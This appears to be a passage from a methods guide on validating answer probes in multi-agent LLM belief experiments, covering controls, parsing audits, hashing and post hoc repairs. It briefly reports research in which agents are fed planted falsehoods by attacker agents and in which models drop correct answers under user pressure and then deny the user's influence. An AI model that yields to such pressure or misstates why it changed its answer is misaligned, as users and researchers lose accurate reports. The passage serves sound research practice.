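Step 5 is to ask the question with an empty history. An agent that knows nothing about Priya should answer "unknown", so any other answer shows how the model tends to guess. In the example, 100 samples produce 78 "unknown", 20 "yes" and 2 "no".

This bias towards "yes" matters because "yes" is correct when the booking stands and wrong when the manager has cancelled it. Suppose 10% of agents in both conditions lose track of the booking and answer as the model does with no context. Their guesses would add 2 percentage points to accuracy in the first condition and 0.2 points in the second, creating a false difference of 1.8 points. Without the "unknown" option, the same agents might say "yes" nine times out of ten, and the false difference would be 8 points.

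Ackerman balanced his conditions so that a model would score 50% by always choosing the same one of the two plausible actions. This prevents a constant answer from looking like skill overall, but a constant answer can still distort a comparison in which each condition has only one right answer. To address this, the experimenter can ask half of the agents in each condition the reverse question, "Has Priya lost Room 4 for 3 pm on Tuesday?"

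Huang and colleagues ran this kind of control twice. Before the experiment, a model answered each candidate question several times without any context, and the researchers dropped a question if more than 5% of the answers gave the planted falsehood. They then asked every agent the question before the discussion started, while the agents' memories were still empty, and only 0.2% gave the false answer. However, a control with an empty history can't reveal a bias that appears only when the agent has something to read.

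### Other wordings and the marking

For step 6, the experimenter questions the agent again in the pilot runs, 50 in each condition. Repeating the original question changes 2 of the 100 answers, and a paraphrase, "Is the room still Priya's at that time?", changes 3. Answers to the reverse question contradict the original answers in 4 runs, 2 in each condition. The wording therefore has little effect beyond ordinary variation. Larger differences would be a reason to revise the question or report a range, as the differences between Moore and colleagues' probe formats show.

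The draft question would also have passed this test. "Is Room 4 reserved at that time?" has the same double meaning, and "Is Room 4 free at that time?" would get a consistent "no". Paraphrases and complement pairs test whether answers agree with one another, so they can't detect a misreading that occurs with every version. The told-state control can detect it because it compares the answer with a fact the agent has just read.

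For step 7, a colleague who doesn't know the condition or the recorded mark reads all 100 pilot replies. Four replies, all from runs with a cancellation, begin "Yes, I saw the notice" and then say that Priya has lost the room. The parser took the first word and recorded "yes". The experimenter changes the parser to accept only the exact labels and record everything else as unreadable. Because this changes the marking, the experimenter must rerun the told-state control in both conditions.

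A parsing bug can favour the method that researchers are testing, as happened in Zavattari and colleagues' software. Their program didn't stop one model, OLMo-3, at the end of its turn, so the next speaker's label was added to its reply, turning "d1" into "d1user". The parser then misread the unmodified model's answers, which made the researchers' modified versions look better. They found the bug because they required the unmodified model to behave as it had during data collection before they looked at any modified one. After they fixed it, the rates from this check and from data collection agreed within 8 percentage points in all 13 comparisons.

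Repeating an old measurement in this way can expose a software fault even when every reply that a person reads looks normal, so it is worth doing alongside an audit of individual replies.

### Freezing the probe

Once the probe passes, the experimenter freezes the question, answer options, key, parser and exclusion rules, and saves a hash of the files containing them. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. In practice, any change to the file produces a different code, so recomputing the hash later shows whether anything has changed.

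Basta and colleagues froze their list of pressure statements and published its hash. They also wrote a program to confirm that every statement used in the experiment came from that list and that each model's version stayed the same throughout. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* also used a frozen list of acceptable answers for each question and recorded hashes of its source files.

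A hash printed in the final paper shows only that the released file is the one the researchers refer to. To show that the file existed before the results, they have to post the hash publicly, with a verifiable date, before the main run. Zavattari and colleagues wrote down their predictions and pass marks in advance but decline to call this preregistration, because they filed nothing with an outside registry and readers have to trust them about the order of events.

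The experimenter in the example then does the main run, with 200 agents in each condition. The agents answer correctly in 194 cases (97%) when the booking stands and in 178 cases (89%) when the manager has cancelled it. The told-state control does not rule out a fault of up to 3% in the cancelled condition, but that could account for only about 3 points of the 8-point difference.

### What to publish

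Other researchers can mark the answers again only if they have:

- the exact prompt, including the system prompt, answer options and format instruction
- the saved context for each answer, or a program that rebuilds it
- every raw answer, including unreadable ones
- the key, the program that computes it, and the parser or judge prompt
- the exclusion rules, with the number of exclusions in each condition
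- the results of the controls in each condition

Okcu and colleagues print the templates for all 38 of their questions and count invalid replies as part of the results. Basta and colleagues describe a fuller release that includes the prompts, the questions with their reference answers, a record of every conversation and the code that produces each table. These files would let readers repeat the analysis without calling a model, but the preprint's link to them is still a placeholder, so readers can't open them yet.

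Saving the answers matters because running the experiment again may not reproduce them. Basta and colleagues found that the same conversation could produce different replies even at temperature 0. One of the models they tested, GPT-6 Luna Pro, also adds about 1,425 tokens of text to every prompt, which outside researchers can't see and the company could presumably change. Saving the scenario files matters too. The researchers generated their customer-support scenarios from a fixed seed, but they point out that the study can be reproduced from the released scenario file, not from the seed.

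### When a fault turns up after the results

Suppose the experimenter had skipped the controls, used the draft question and found accuracies of 97% and 34%. A colleague then points out that Daniel's booking makes "yes" a true answer. The experimenter should put the repaired question through the same controls, then ask it from the saved contexts in both conditions, even though only one condition's accuracy looks wrong. Huang and colleagues likewise re-asked agents from discussions without attackers as well as from those with three attackers.

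The new question has to replace the old one in the context. If the new question is added to the end of the same conversation, the agent can see its earlier answer and may take the second question as a hint that the answer was wrong. In Basta and colleagues' experiment, asking a model up to three times to double-check its answer changed as many as 21% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, depending on the model.

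The paper should then report both results, 34% and 89%, and label the second post hoc, because the experimenter chose the wording after seeing the data. Someone who can try five new wordings may settle on the one that gives the result they want. Choosing the wording by its told-state score limits that freedom, since the right answers in the control don't depend on the hypothesis. A new set of runs, with the repaired question's wording fixed beforehand, would test the finding properly.

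Basta and colleagues wrote a rule to identify explanations that referred to the wrong message, rather than asking their misread question again. The rule caught at least 11.8% of them, and they published the results with and without the explanations it caught. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rule removed 44% of the explanations the model gave after abandoning a correct answer, and the rate at which the model denied the user's influence fell from 11.2% to 3.6%. For Ministral 3 8B, the denial rate stayed at about 30%. The misreading had therefore distorted the comparison between models as well as the overall denial rate.

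Publishing both figures lets readers see how much the fault mattered. But unlike re-asking, exclusion doesn't reveal how the models that misread the question would have answered if they had understood it. Those models may differ from the rest, so readers can't infer their answers from the remaining explanations.

Basta and colleagues also corrected how they assessed explanations. A pilot had shown that one label per explanation wasn't enough, because a model could both credit the user and admit its own mistake. They replaced the label with two questions and reassessed all the stored explanations.

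People are more likely to look for a fault when they dislike a result, so it helps readers to know how a fault was found and which result it favoured. Zavattari and colleagues disclose that when they audited the OLMo-3 bug, they already knew it had favoured their method. They also corrected three typing errors in a human annotator's labels, and report the agreement before the correction (a kappa of 0.791) and after (at least 0.90).

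If the contexts are gone or the model is no longer available, the experimenter cannot re-ask the questions. They can still calculate the result twice, counting the affected answers first as all correct and then as all wrong, and publish the range between the two results. If that range includes zero effect, they should withdraw the claim.
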